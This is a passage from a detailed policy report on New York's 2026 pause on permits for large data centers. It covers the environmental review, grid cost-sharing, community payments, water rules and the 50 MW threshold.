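The groups also say the draft treats the state's climate law as a consideration when it is a legal mandate. They are partly right. The law requires agencies to "consider" whether a decision would interfere with the state's greenhouse gas limits, and to justify the decision if it would. But it also prohibits agency decisions that disproportionately burden disadvantaged communities, and it gives the PSC a target of zero-emission electricity by 2040. That target is hard to reconcile with a conference based on the assumption that fossil power would be used for that long.

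### DEC's part in the review

Hochul assigned the review to DPS, although DEC knows more about air, water and wildlife. The 24 groups say the draft does not describe what DEC or the Health Department will do. Weiser says DEC has only an undefined supporting role, with no authority over the review's scope, methods or findings.

Kathleen Nolan of the environmental group Catskill Mountainkeeper told the October rally that the PSC should either expand its study dramatically or let another agency, such as DEC, lead or co-lead it. She said the review should be as diligent as the one on fracking. Unlike the order, the bill gives the environmental report to DEC, which must consult DPS, the Health Department and others, according to the text published by the New York State Assembly. Earthjustice says Hochul has indicated that she will sign the bill.

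DPS has some experience with environmental reviews. In 2024 it issued a draft scope for another impact statement, after a new law consolidated the reviews and permits for large renewable energy projects and power lines, according to a notice from the New York State Department of Environmental Conservation (2024). It also makes sense for the PSC to lead a review of rules that only it can adopt.

DEC's role under SEQRA depends on how the PSC describes the action. If the action includes building data centers, DEC issues many of the permits, which makes it an "involved" agency, one that must approve part of the action and make its own findings. If the action is a change in grid rules, DEC has nothing to approve and is only an "interested" agency, one that has relevant knowledge but can do little more than comment. The PSC could clarify DEC's practical role by stating in the final scope which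 parts of the study DEC will write or check.

The groups also want the GEIS to evaluate a mandatory state permit for every new or expanding data center. They say that even the largest data centers can avoid state permits, depending on where and how developers build them. The PSC probably couldn't create a mandatory permit without the Legislature.

According to *Who pays for AI?*, the PSC has replied that its draft already includes water, air quality, public health and effects on communities. That answers the claim that the draft left those subjects out, but not the objections about the baseline, the optional methods or DEC's role. The final scope would be the natural place for the PSC to respond to those objections.

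### What a finished GEIS does for later projects

Once DPS finishes the GEIS, local boards and DEC may be able to use it when they review individual data centers. SEQRA's regulations describe four possible results:

| How the new project compares with the GEIS | What SEQRA then requires |
|---|---|
| It meets the conditions and thresholds in the GEIS or its findings | No further SEQRA review |
| The GEIS covers it adequately, but the findings do not | Amended findings |
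| The GEIS does not cover it adequately, but it will do no significant harm | A negative declaration |
| The GEIS does not cover it adequately, and it may do significant harm | A supplemental impact statement |

Suppose the findings cover data centers of up to 100 MW that use closed cooling, generate no power on site except in emergencies and stay below 40 dBA at the nearest house at night. An 80 MW project that meets those conditions might need no further SEQRA review. If its developer added gas turbines that the GEIS had not studied, the agency leading the review would probably need to write a supplement on air pollution, but it would not have to study the cooling system again.

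Even the first project would need its permits. DEC would apply its usual standards for air, water and wetlands, and the town could refuse the site plan. Many projects will also need some review of their own whatever the GEIS contains, because a statewide study cannot establish whether a particular field floods or a rare turtle nests beside an access road.

The time a developer saves depends on how specific the GEIS is. Under SEQRA's regulations, a GEIS and its findings should set out the conditions for approving later projects. A condition such as "keep noise to acceptable levels" would give a planning board no standard to check a project against, so the board would have to do its own study. A decibel limit that specifies where and when to measure could save the board months. Developers therefore also have a reason to want the PSC to replace some uses of "may" in the draft with numbers, even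 if they would choose different numbers from Earthjustice's.

A GEIS can also go out of date, as the 1992 drilling study did when companies began using far more water per well. If a new generation of AI chips needed a different kind of cooling, a board could still rely on the old findings for traffic or farmland, but it might need a supplement on water.

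## What the order requires on grid costs, community payments and water

Besides the GEIS, the order directs state agencies to address what data centers should pay for the grid, what they should offer the towns that host them, and whether the state's water rules are suitable for data centers. This work doesn't affect the length of the pause, so DEC could resume issuing permits before the state decides who pays for a new substation.

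The deadlines below follow Davis Polk's account of the order and run from July 14:

| Task | Agency | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Community Investment Framework | Empire State Development (ESD) | September 12, 2026 (60 days) | Released September 15 |
| Form an interconnection working group | DPS | September 12, 2026 (60 days) | Unclear |
| Report to the PSC on interconnection | DPS and the working group | October 12, 2026 (90 days) | Unclear |
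| Consider a Grid Acceleration Fund | DPS | None reported | No payment formula announced as of October 7 |
| Report on the water withdrawal rules | DEC | July 14, 2027 (12 months) | Not yet due |

DPS only has to consider the fund, although it could cost developers more than anything else on the list.

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

A utility recovers the cost of its wires and substations from its customers over several decades, including the cost of any bigger substation it builds for a data center. If the data center pays more than it costs to serve, it helps pay for the existing grid, and other customers' bills can fall. But their bills rise if the utility spreads the cost of the substation over all its customers, or if the data center uses much less power than its developer promised.

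Even if a data center pays for all the wires it needs, its demand for electricity can still raise other customers' bills. The grid operator runs the cheapest power plants first, so extra demand brings in more expensive ones, and the last plant needed sets the market price for all. New York uses roughly 150 million MWh a year. If new demand raised the average wholesale price by $1 per MWh, buyers would pay about $150 million more each year, or less if they had already bought some of that electricity at fixed prices.

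"Beneficiary pays" means that whoever benefits from a grid investment should pay for it. According to DLA Piper (2026), the working group is to apply this principle to network upgrades and to the cost of "resource adequacy", which means having enough power plants to meet the highest demand. Suppose a utility builds a $60 million substation for a data center but would otherwise have spent $15 million replacing worn-out equipment there. Other customers benefit by the $15 million they would have paid for the replacement, so the data center should pay the other $45 million.

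The cost of power plants is harder to divide this way. If a data center and a chip factory both open in the year an old plant closes, all three contribute to the shortage, and nobody can trace a new plant's output to one of the two buyers. The state could charge each large user for its share of demand at the yearly peak, but a user that had been there for 30 years would pay the same rate as one that arrived last month.

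### The Grid Acceleration Fund

Accounts differ on whether the order requires DPS to create this fund. MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* reports that DPS "will also create" it. Thompson Hine says agencies must "evaluate" creating it, and Davis Polk says DPS must "consider" it. Assemblymember Anna Kelles also says DPS must consider it in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, which contrasts the order with the bill's stronger protections for ratepayers. MeriTalk SLG is almost certainly wrong, and DPS could study the fund and decide against it.

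As Davis Polk describes it, the fund would have four main parts. Developers would pay some of the cost of grid improvements upfront. They would take part in demand response, cutting their electricity use when the grid is under strain. They would also support purchases of clean energy and pay into an insurance pool against "stranded assets", equipment that a utility has built for a customer who never arrives.

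Demand response could help a great deal, because the grid needs enough power plants to meet demand in its few busiest hours. A 300 MW data center that cut its use by a third on the hottest afternoons would free 100 MW, nearly half of the shortage NYISO expects in 2033. It could postpone some of its work, such as training an AI model. If it ran diesel generators instead, people nearby would breathe the exhaust on days when the air is often already bad.

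The upfront payments and the insurance pool both deal with cancelled projects. Suppose a utility with 500,000 customers spends $100 million on a substation and a power line for a 200 MW data center, then the developer cancels and nobody else needs the equipment. If every $10 million the utility has invested costs its customers $1 million a year in depreciation, interest, profit and taxes, and they share this equally, each customer would pay $20 a year. The PSC could make the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss, but regulators usually let a utility recover spending that was sensible at the time.

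Without protection, each customer pays $20 a year for a substation that serves no one. If the developer had paid a nonrefundable $60 million upfront, $40 million would remain, or $8 a year per customer. If 20 developers had each paid $2.5 million into an insurance pool, the resulting $50 million could cover that remainder.

| What happens | Cost left for customers | Each customer pays per year |
|---|---|---|
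| One cancellation, no protection | $100 million | $20 |
| One cancellation, $60 million paid upfront | $40 million | $8 |
| One cancellation, upfront payment and pool | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three such cancellations, upfront payments and pool | $70 million | $14 |

The last row is the main concern. Data center projects all depend on demand for AI, so a slump could lead several developers to cancel at once, and the pool would then run out when customers needed it. Insurance works well for house fires because they rarely all happen in the same year. DPS could require larger upfront payments, which don't depend on how many other projects fail, but small developers would find these hard to afford.

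A project that shrinks can also leave other customers with costs. If a developer reserves 200 MW and then uses 60 MW, the utility has built far more than it needed to. MeriTalk SLG describes the fund's protections as covering projects that are "delayed, reduced, or canceled", so DPS may consider reduced projects too. A common remedy is a contract that makes the data center pay for a minimum amount of power each month, whether or not it uses it.

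DPS cannot impose most of this by itself, because the PSC sets utility rates. Earthjustice (2026) pointed out on the day of the signing that many of the binding measures, including special rates for data centers, would have to come from the PSC. Weiser, the Tompkins County legislator, objects to the wording that data centers "may" have to pay upfront for the upgrades they cause, because she thinks payment should be required. She is right that the order gives customers no new protection for now, but DPS would have had trouble writing a firm formula by July 14, before it had the working group's advice.

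### When does the working group report?

Davis Polk says the group's report is due within 90 days "of the Order", or by October 12. Thompson Hine and MeriTalk SLG also give 60 days to form the group and 90 days to report, but do not say when the 90 days begin. If they began when DPS formed the group, and DPS took the full 60 days, the report would be due on December 11.

October 12 is the better answer because Davis Polk's account is the only one of the three to give a starting point, and the other two are consistent with it. That date would leave a group formed on the last permitted day only 30 days for a large task. Thompson Hine says the group must review how the state connects large users and send recommendations to the PSC.

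It is unclear whether DPS met either date. A late report could leave DPS staff with less information for the white paper due in February.

### Should data centers supply their own power?

When the PSC opened its Energize NY case in February, Hochul wanted large users to cover the cost of connecting to the grid, according to FingerLakes1's *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026). By October, the PSC was also developing rules requiring data centers to supply their own energy or pay a premium for grid power, according to the outlet's *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026). The state had not announced final rates, formulas or starting dates.

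The size of the premium will largely determine what developers do. A 300 MW data center running all year uses 2,628,000 MWh, so a premium of $10 per MWh would cost it about $26 million a year. Many developers would probably pay that and stay on the grid. At $50 per MWh the cost would be about $131 million a year, and an on-site gas plant would start to look attractive.

A data center that brings its own power plant does not compete with households for limited electricity, which is an advantage in a state that expects a shortage in 2033. But its owner will probably still want a grid connection for the days when its turbines break down, and the utility then has to keep wires and spare capacity ready for a customer that rarely uses them. The rules would need to make the owner pay for that backup, or other customers would pay for it.

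The main objection is pollution. Earthjustice expects gas to supply most of the power at such projects. It wants every AI data center to provide "new, renewable energy to the grid" that matches or exceeds its full demand from the day it opens. The word "new" matters because if a data center buys the output of an existing hydroelectric dam, the dam's former customers have to get their power elsewhere, probably from gas.

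Matching the full demand would take a lot of construction. If solar panels produce on average 15 percent of their maximum output, a 50 MW data center needs about 333 MW of them to match its use over a year. It would still draw on other power plants at night unless it also had batteries or wind turbines. Since new generation can take longer to build than a data center, Earthjustice's condition would delay many projects and probably stop some. Its supporters may be willing to accept that.

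The order is closer to Earthjustice's position than is the choice between having data centers supply their own power and charging them a premium. According to Davis Polk, DPS must also consider making data centers fund new clean generation or battery storage that is dedicated to their operations and fits the state's clean energy goals. Gas turbines would not meet such a requirement. Best Law Firms' *NYPSC Institutes Proceeding on Large-Load Interconnection Reform* (2026) also lists consistency with the state's climate law among the aims of the PSC's case. The PSC could combine self-supply with the clean energy goals by requiring that any power a data center supplies for itself be clean.

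### The Community Investment Framework

ESD published an outline of its guidance for local governments in July and took comments until August 13. Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) quotes ESD as calling the framework a "standardized expectation" for large projects, with room for each town to adapt it. ESD planned to include a sample agreement between a developer and a host community.

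Under the outline, developers would promise to limit noise and light, pay prevailing wages, hire locally, and report publicly on a project's benefits and environmental effects. They would also pay into a community investment fund. The town could spend the money on nearly everything a local government does, including roads, sewers, libraries, housing, child care, broadband, fire stations and schools.

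Some of those uses help a whole town, while others, such as child care scholarships, go to particular families. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany objected to paying for benefits that go to particular families. Its *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) asks for community-wide measures that reduce a data center's harm, "Not Goodies to Buy Off Individual Residents". A new sewer line does more to address a data center's effects than a scholarship does, though a family that can't afford child care might reasonably prefer the scholarship.

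The September 12 deadline fell on a Saturday, and ESD released the final framework the following Tuesday. That day, Reuters reporter Jasper Ward (2026) reported in *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* that the framework recommends local governments seek at least $1 million for every megawatt of utility demand. The July outline recommended the same figure. ESD's president, Hope Knight, explained that data centers "are not major local job generators", so a town cannot count on the wages a factory would bring.

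*New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026) reports that the framework also advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and abandoned sites. A town that spends its money on a new fire station has to pay the firefighters every year afterward, and a developer that goes bankrupt may leave behind a large empty building.

At $1 million per megawatt, a 300 MW data center would owe its host community $300 million. Stream's 500 MW project at STAMP would owe $500 million, about 2.6 percent of its reported $19 billion cost. Hochul said East Fishkill residents faced a proposal for a 1 GW data center, which would owe $1 billion. The town's board has unanimously adopted a three-year moratorium.

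These amounts are far above what other places have received. Hodgson Russ calls the figures in the outline "significantly higher" than those in typical host agreements. In Lancaster, Pennsylvania, a data center project agreed to pay $20 million for economic development and sustainability, according to Third Way's *No Free Ride*. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* describes two agreements in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. QTS agreed to pay up to $18 million over 18 to 20 years, and Google agreed to pay about $350,000 to $400,000 a year for each building over 15 to 20 years, up to $8 million per building. Both companies also received large property tax exemptions, so the city's net gain is smaller than these payments.

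Published accounts of New York's benchmark do not include a payment schedule, and the timing of payments greatly affects their value. If a developer paid $300 million in 20 yearly installments of $15 million, the payments would be worth about $187 million today at a 5 percent discount rate. A town should also ask what happens to the remaining installments if the data center closes in year eight.

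Morales' article estimates that the proposal could bring New York towns more than $9 billion. Reaching that total would require at least 9,000 MW of new data centers, all paying in full. At NYISO's upper forecast of 2,880 MW by 2040, the total would be at most $2.9 billion.

Tying the benchmark to "utility demand" could also reduce payments from data centers that generate their own power. If the term is read literally, a 300 MW data center that generated 200 MW from its own gas turbines would have a utility demand of 100 MW and a benchmark of $100 million, not $300 million. Its neighbors would get less money despite the added pollution from the turbines. Unless the town negotiated over the whole load, a developer choosing between generating its own power and paying the premium would have one more reason to build the turbines.

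### Does the framework bind anyone?

The benchmark does not bind developers or towns. Buffalo television reporter Adam Beam (2026), in *Gov. Hochul introduces 'Community Investment Framework' for AI data centers*, described the framework's contents as "suggestions". A town may ask for more than $1 million per megawatt, accept less or ask for nothing, and a developer may refuse. The town has the most bargaining power before it rezones land for a project or before a local development agency grants tax breaks, because a developer has no right to either.

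The framework's recommendations could become requirements. Hodgson Russ wrote in the summer that it was unclear whether the state would put the framework into its regulations. By December 4 Hochul wanted large data centers to make binding commitments to host communities before they receive state environmental permits, according to FingerLakes1's *Seneca Lake Guardian pushes back on Hochul’s plans for large data centers* (2026). DEC would probably need new legal authority to refuse a permit for lack of such a commitment, since its permit laws cover air, water and land. With that authority, developers could find it very hard to refuse the recommended $1 million per megawatt.

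### Negotiating before the harm is known

Weiser thinks the state has done things in the wrong order. ESD recommended the payments on September 15, two days before the PSC issued even a draft scope for the environmental review. Weiser writes that this "sounds more like a bribe than good public policy", and that a town should discuss benefits only after the project has been found environmentally acceptable. She worries most about poor communities, which may feel unable to refuse the money. Seneca Lake Guardian, a local environmental group, says Hochul's plans would leave residents' electric bills, water and quality of life at risk.

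Hochul responds that towns need help now. She said in October that small municipalities, some with only part-time staff, can struggle to negotiate with large technology companies, and that data centers "will only go in communities that want them." *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, also welcomes the guidance as a way for towns to get some benefit from data centers without resorting to blanket bans.

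Some towns had started preparing before ESD finished. In the Town of Lysander's *Community Benefits Agreement Suggestions from the committee members* (July 2026), the members suggest that the developer pay for all upgrades to electricity, water, sewers, roads and drainage, cover any rise in what others pay for energy and water, and add more electricity to the system than the data center takes. Their headings include investment funds, infrastructure, labor and transparency, which are also subjects the order assigns to ESD.

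Since the order does not pause local approvals, a town could sign an agreement before the GEIS is finished. Withholding the guidance until 2027 would not have prevented that, and the town would have had to negotiate without it. But Weiser's concern is also sound, because a board that has been promised $300 million will find it hard to judge a noise study impartially. A town can protect itself by waiting to sign until its own SEQRA review is finished, or by keeping the right to reopen the agreement if the GEIS finds unexpected harm.

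### The water withdrawal report

DEC must report by July 14, 2027 on whether its water withdrawal rules need changing for data centers. Davis Polk identifies the rules as Parts 601 and 602 of Title 6 of the state's regulations. MeriTalk SLG adds that DEC is to consider reporting requirements and guidance for large water customers as well as new regulations.

Part 601 contains the main permit threshold of 100,000 gallons a day, which is based on pumping capacity rather than expected use. A pump that runs at 70 gallons a minute can move 100,800 gallons in a day, so it needs a permit even if the owner runs it for only an hour. Part 602 sets a lower threshold for wells on Long Island, including Brooklyn and Queens. It requires a permit if the wells on a property can together pump more than 45 gallons a minute, or 64,800 gallons a day.

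A large data center that cools its servers by evaporating water would easily exceed both thresholds. At a commonly cited average of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, 50 MW of servers would use about 570,000 gallons a day. But if the data center buys that water from a town, the town holds the withdrawal permit and the data center doesn't need one. The town has to go back to DEC only if the new customer would push its withdrawals above the amount its permit allows.

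The present rules apply to whoever operates the pumps, not to the customers whose water use strains a small reservoir. This is probably the most important gap for DEC to examine. DEC could recommend that data centers report how much water they buy. It could also set a standard for how much water they may use per megawatt-hour, since the law already limits permits to amounts that DEC considers reasonable.

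Even a firm recommendation would take time to take effect, because DEC has a year to decide whether it needs a new regulation and would then have to go through rulemaking. If DPS finishes the GEIS by next July, as Hochul expects, DEC will still be using its current water rules when it reviews the first applications after the pause.

### The September reporting requirements

On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the next steps for reporting requirements under the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law separate from the order. The requirements apply to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Mark Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*, presented them as rules for "data center developers and operators", and some readers may have taken them for part of the order.

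That act requires the companies to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Nicholas Spangler reported in Newsday's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) that registration was to begin in November and enforcement in January. He mentions the July order separately, as an earlier attempt to put some controls on the industry.

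The confusion may come from the word "developer", which can mean a company that trains AI models or one that constructs buildings. A real estate company that builds a 200 MW data center and rents it out has nothing to report under the RAISE Act unless it also develops advanced models. A company that trains such a model in Texas may have to report to New York even if it builds nothing in the state.

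## What the order leaves open for facilities under 50 megawatts

The order does not pause anything for data centers under 50 MW, which Hodgson Russ lists as an exception to the pause. DEC handles their permit applications on its usual timetable, projects that need a discretionary approval must still go through SEQRA, and local governments decide on zoning and site plans as before. A site just under the threshold can still be large. One that draws a constant 45 MW uses 394,200 MWh a year, about as much as 57,500 average New York homes.

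### A 45 MW project, step by step

Suppose a company wants to build a 45 MW data center on 15 acres of farmland. The company would buy water from the town, send its wastewater to the public sewer and install 18 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each.

The town's planning board reviews the site plan and leads the SEQRA review, which may require an impact statement on the generators and cooling fans. The board can then refuse the plan or approve it with conditions, such as a wall to block noise or a ban on testing generators at night.

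The company also needs an air permit from DEC, unless it limits the generators' hours enough to qualify for a registration instead. If DEC asks whether the application involves a data center, the company has to say yes, and it should be ready to show that the site cannot use 50 MW. DEC decides within its normal deadlines and can refuse the permit if the emissions would break its rules. The company probably needs only coverage under the general stormwater permit to clear the land.

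The local utility studies the grid connection. NYISO probably does not, because its process for users on local lines starts above 80 MW. Once the company has its other approvals, the town's building inspector must issue a building permit if the plans meet the code.

The neighbors therefore keep the protections they had before July 14, including a planning board and a state agency that can each reject the project. But nobody in this process has to add its 45 MW to the demand from other data centers planned around the state. SEQRA requires agencies to consider cumulative effects, but mainly those of related projects, such as the phases of one plan. If three unrelated companies propose data centers in three towns on the same power line, each planning board could reasonably conclude that its project makes little difference to the grid.

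Local boards can still require environmental reviews for projects under 50 MW, as a case in Rockland County shows. The data center company DataBank wants to add a 15 MW second phase to its site in Orangetown. Its lawyer, Lino Sciarretta, said the order does not apply because the two phases together are under 50 MW, according to Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. But six days before the signing, the town's planning board had voted to require an environmental review that DataBank hoped to avoid, as Guerra (2026) reported in *Orangetown Planning Board denies DataBank’s request to avoid environmental review*.

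Food & Water Watch, which opposed the expansion, celebrated the unanimous vote in *Orangetown Planning Board Requires Environmental Impact Study for Data Center Expansion* (2026) as delaying the project indefinitely. That slightly overstates the effect, since the board required a study but has not refused the project, and DataBank largely controls how soon it submits a draft. Still, a full impact statement can easily take a year, about as long as Hochul expects her pause to last.

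### Will standards from the GEIS apply to smaller sites?

The order directs DPS to study data centers, and its definition of a data center includes the 50 MW threshold, so on a strict reading DPS has to study only sites at or above that size. But the PSC case in which DPS is preparing the GEIS concerns "large loads", which could include smaller sites. Beveridge & Diamond expects agencies to use the GEIS when they evaluate the effects of data centers, and the firm mentions no minimum size.

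Developers of small sites might want the GEIS to cover them, because a 45 MW project that met its conditions might then need no further SEQRA review. If the GEIS covered only larger sites, an 80 MW project might avoid a review that the 45 MW project still had to go through. In either case, a planning board could use the GEIS's method for measuring noise.

The PSC or DEC would have to adopt any binding new standards separately, and could choose a different threshold for each. Some standards make sense at any size. For example, Hochul has suggested requiring developers to post bonds in case their data centers become obsolete, according to WAMC's *Kenwood data center developers try to assuage community concerns* (2026). An abandoned 45 MW building would leave a town with much the same problem as a 55 MW one.

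### Which other directives reach smaller sites

Several of the order's other directives cover "large loads" or large water users as well as data centers. The table follows the descriptions by Davis Polk, Hodgson Russ and Greenberg Traurig:

| Directive | Whom it concerns | Does it reach a 45 MW data center? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit pause | Data centers of 50 MW or more | No |
| Interconnection working group | Data centers and other large loads | Probably |
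| Grid Acceleration Fund | Large-load customers, including data centers | Possibly, if DPS creates the fund |
| Water withdrawal review | Large water users, including data centers | Yes, if it uses enough water |
| Community Investment Framework | Towns negotiating with data center developers | Only if the town chooses to use it |

A 45 MW site is not a "data center" under the order, but it can still be an "other large load". Treating it as one would make sense because a utility has to build much the same equipment for a 45 MW customer as for a 50 MW one. The PSC could also create service classes (sets of rates and conditions for a type of customer) that start well below 50 MW.

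A data center's water use depends more on its type of cooling than on whether it falls under the 50 MW threshold. A 45 MW site with 35 MW of servers might use almost no water with a closed cooling system, but it would use about 400,000 gallons a day with evaporative cooling. That is four times the level at which the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) usually requires a withdrawal permit.

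A town can apply the community framework to a project of any size. At the recommended $1 million per megawatt, it could ask the developer of a 45 MW site for $45 million.

Hodgson Russ thinks the rules that result from this work may affect data centers more in the long run than the pause does. Those rules are the only part of the order likely to directly affect a site under 50 MW.

### When a small site grows

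If the 45 MW data center later adds 10 MW, it would exceed the 50 MW threshold, and DEC would probably have to hold any discretionary permit application for the new part until the pause ends. The owner might also need the planning board to approve a new site plan and reopen the SEQRA review.

A developer may not be able to avoid the moratorium by building a larger campus in phases under 50 MW. DC Byte reads the moratorium as applying to a development's overall power requirements, "not simply the size of the first construction phase." On that reading, DEC must hold the applications for a 45 MW first phase if the company plans a 90 MW campus. SEQRA's regulations also discourage "segmentation", which means dividing a project so that no agency reviews the whole. If a developer described a 90 MW campus to its investors and a 45 MW building to DEC, its statements to investors would be evidence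 that the building was part of a larger project.

If the developer really hasn't decided on a second phase, it can build the first now and apply for the second later. The second phase would have to meet whatever standards the state had adopted by then.

### The incentive to stay under the line

Davis Polk advises clients with early-stage projects to consider whether they can restructure them below 50 MW. This is ordinary legal advice and isn't evidence that anyone has followed it. The appeal of restructuring depends mostly on how far a project exceeds 50 MW to begin with.

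Suppose the profit from a site is proportional to its size, and the developer discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. Waiting a year for the pause to end then costs about 9 percent of the project's value:

| Planned size | Loss from cutting to 49 MW | Loss from waiting one year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 MW | 8% | 9% | Shrink |
| 60 MW | 18% | 9% | Wait |
| 300 MW | 84% | 9% | Wait |

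In this example, shrinking pays only for projects below about 54 MW. If the pause lasted two years, the cost of waiting would rise to about 17 percent, and shrinking would pay for projects up to about 59 MW. The order has no expiry date, so a cautious developer might shrink a somewhat larger project than these figures suggest. Being able to add the missing megawatts after the pause also makes starting small more attractive.

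A developer could instead divide a big project among several sites that don't adjoin. Ten separate 49 MW sites would add

10 × 49 MW = 490 MW

with no pause, while a single 50 MW site would have to wait. That is nearly as much as all the large users that entered service in New York over the past decade, and more than twice the 225 MW shortage that NYISO expects in 2033.

The order leaves a gap because a developer could split a large project into facilities under 50 megawatts, though doing so would be expensive. Ten facilities would require ten pieces of land, ten grid connections and approval from up to ten towns. Splitting would also suit companies that answer users' questions, which can be handled in many buildings, better than companies training large AI models, which want their chips close together.

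Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) warns that a project designed to stay below 50 MW could still face a 20 MW threshold if Hochul and the Legislature reach a compromise. Since the bill exempts projects already under construction, a developer with a 45 MW project has a reason to break ground before any compromise.

No developer appears to have publicly reduced a project to less than 50 MW because of the order. DataBank shrank its second phase from 145,000 square feet to about 78,000, but it presented the smaller plan in March, before the order, according to the Rockland County Business Journal. TeraWulf's revised plan for Lansing is still for up to about 300 MW.

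It is harder to tell whether the proposed data center at Kenwood, a former convent in Albany, would fall under 50 MW. The owner, EKG Group, asked NYISO for up to 180 MW and later said the data center could use 100 MW, according to an editorial in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The editorial described a 500,000-square-foot building. At a public meeting in August, the developers described a 250,000-square-foot building and said they didn't yet know how many megawatts it would need, WAMC reported. At the same power per square foot, the smaller building would use exactly 50 MW.

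That could easily be a coincidence. EKG had lowered its power estimate before the order, and it plans to open the data center in December 2028, so a pause that ended in mid-2027 might not delay it much. But until the developers know how much power the data center will use, nobody can say whether the order covers it. Bryan Paz-Hernandez, an opponent of the project, asked how the developers could promise that electricity costs would not rise when they didn't know that figure.

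### How many projects fall between 20 and 50 MW?

No one has published a count of proposed New York data centers between 20 and 50 MW. A count from NYISO's queue would be incomplete, because many sites of that size would connect to local lines and never enter the queue. The projects in the queue in May averaged about 248 MW.

The proposals that attract attention are also far above the order's 50 MW threshold. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) describes five: 180 MW at Kenwood, 200 MW in Ilion, 300 MW each in Lysander and the Town of Tonawanda, and 635 MW in Massena. DataBank's 15 MW expansion is below both the order's threshold and the bill's, unless DEC were to count it together with the first phase.

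These examples suggest that lowering the threshold to 20 MW would add little to the total megawatts on hold. But reporters and protesters are more likely to notice a 300 MW campus than a 30 MW building, so there may be many smaller proposals that few people have heard of. DPS could find out how many there are by asking the utilities, since nearly every data center needs a grid connection.

### The case for 50 MW and the case for 20 MW

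The main argument for a 50 MW threshold is that it focuses the pause on the projects that could most strain the grid, while letting developers build the smaller data centers that banks, hospitals and local businesses use. *Data Centers in New York*, by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, similarly complains that local moratoria catch smaller types of data center that "have been around for decades", when the national worry is about sites above 100 MW. The Business Council of New York State, which opposes the bill, argues in *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)* that the bill's definition would also cover some big computing projects that do not function as data centers. Legislators could fix that definition without raising the threshold.

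Supporters of a 20 MW threshold can answer that a 20 MW site is not small. Running all year, it uses 175,200 MWh, about as much as 25,600 New York homes. In a New York State Assembly newsletter (2026), Assemblymember Anna Kelles describes 20 MW as the start of "the largest new data centers" and says the state should understand their effects before it approves more. A lower threshold also makes it harder to avoid the pause by splitting a project. To build about 490 MW, a developer would need 26 sites of 19 MW instead of ten of 49 MW.

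Public campaigns for the bill don't show much about which threshold is better. Senator Kristen Gonzalez has toured the state to build support for it (FingerLakes1, *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026), and about 200 people rallied for it in Lansing (FingerLakes1, *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). But TeraWulf's project there is well above both thresholds, so Lansing's residents would gain more from the bill's other provisions than from the lower threshold. A June poll by the Siena Research Institute found that 46 percent of New Yorkers thought a one-year moratorium on "large data centers" would be good for the state and 21 percent thought it would be bad, but the question didn't specify a size.

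Moratorium bills in other states use different thresholds. As of early June, the Rockefeller Institute listed bills with thresholds of 1 MW in Virginia, 5 MW in South Carolina, 25 MW in Pennsylvania, 50 MW in South Dakota and 100 MW in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin. Maine's legislature passed a bill with a 20 MW threshold, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project at a former mill.

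The most useful evidence about the grid would be the total capacity of proposed data centers between 20 and 50 MW. Forty proposals averaging 35 MW would add 1,400 MW of demand, almost half of NYISO's highest forecast for all large users by 2040, and would be a strong case for a 20 MW threshold. Four such proposals would add only 140 MW, so pausing them would achieve little statewide. It could still matter locally, because a 30 MW data center can overload a rural substation with only 20 MW to spare.

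Megawatts are a much worse guide to water use. With the evaporative cooling described earlier, a site with 20 MW of servers would use about 228,000 gallons a day, probably far more than a 100 MW site with a closed system would. A threshold in gallons would cover the smaller site but not the larger one.

The same is true of noise. If noise grows in proportion to power use, a 50 MW site produces

10 × log₁₀(50 ÷ 20) = about 4 decibels

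more than a 20 MW site with the same equipment. But sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A 20 MW data center 400 feet from a house would therefore be about 2 decibels louder there than a 50 MW one 800 feet away. A setback or a decibel limit would do more for the neighbors than either threshold.

Judging by the publicly known proposals, a 50 MW threshold exempts ordinary data centers while covering nearly all of the capacity that worries people. The best reason to prefer 20 MW is that developers can size projects to stay under 50 MW, and the state has not published the figures that would show whether they are doing so.

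### Local moratoria

Towns don't have to wait for the state to choose a number. Cuddy & Feder counted at least 20 New York communities with active moratoria this summer, some lasting three years. Local boards have taken quite different approaches:

| Town | What it did or proposed in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Dryden | Banned data centers on February 19 | Permanent |
| Lysander | Adopted a moratorium on May 7 | 6 months |
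| York | Held a hearing on a moratorium on July 14 | 12 months |
| Brookhaven | Adopted a moratorium on July 16 | 18 months |
| Lockport | Scheduled a hearing on a moratorium for August 5 | 18 months |
| Orangetown | Adopted a moratorium on August 25 | 6 months |

Some of these measures overlap with the order. Brookhaven acted as opposition grew to a proposed 176.6 MW data center in Yaphank (MacGowan, 2026, *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium*). Lysander acted amid opposition to a 300 MW one. The state's pause may also apply to projects of those sizes, making the local moratorium a second barrier.

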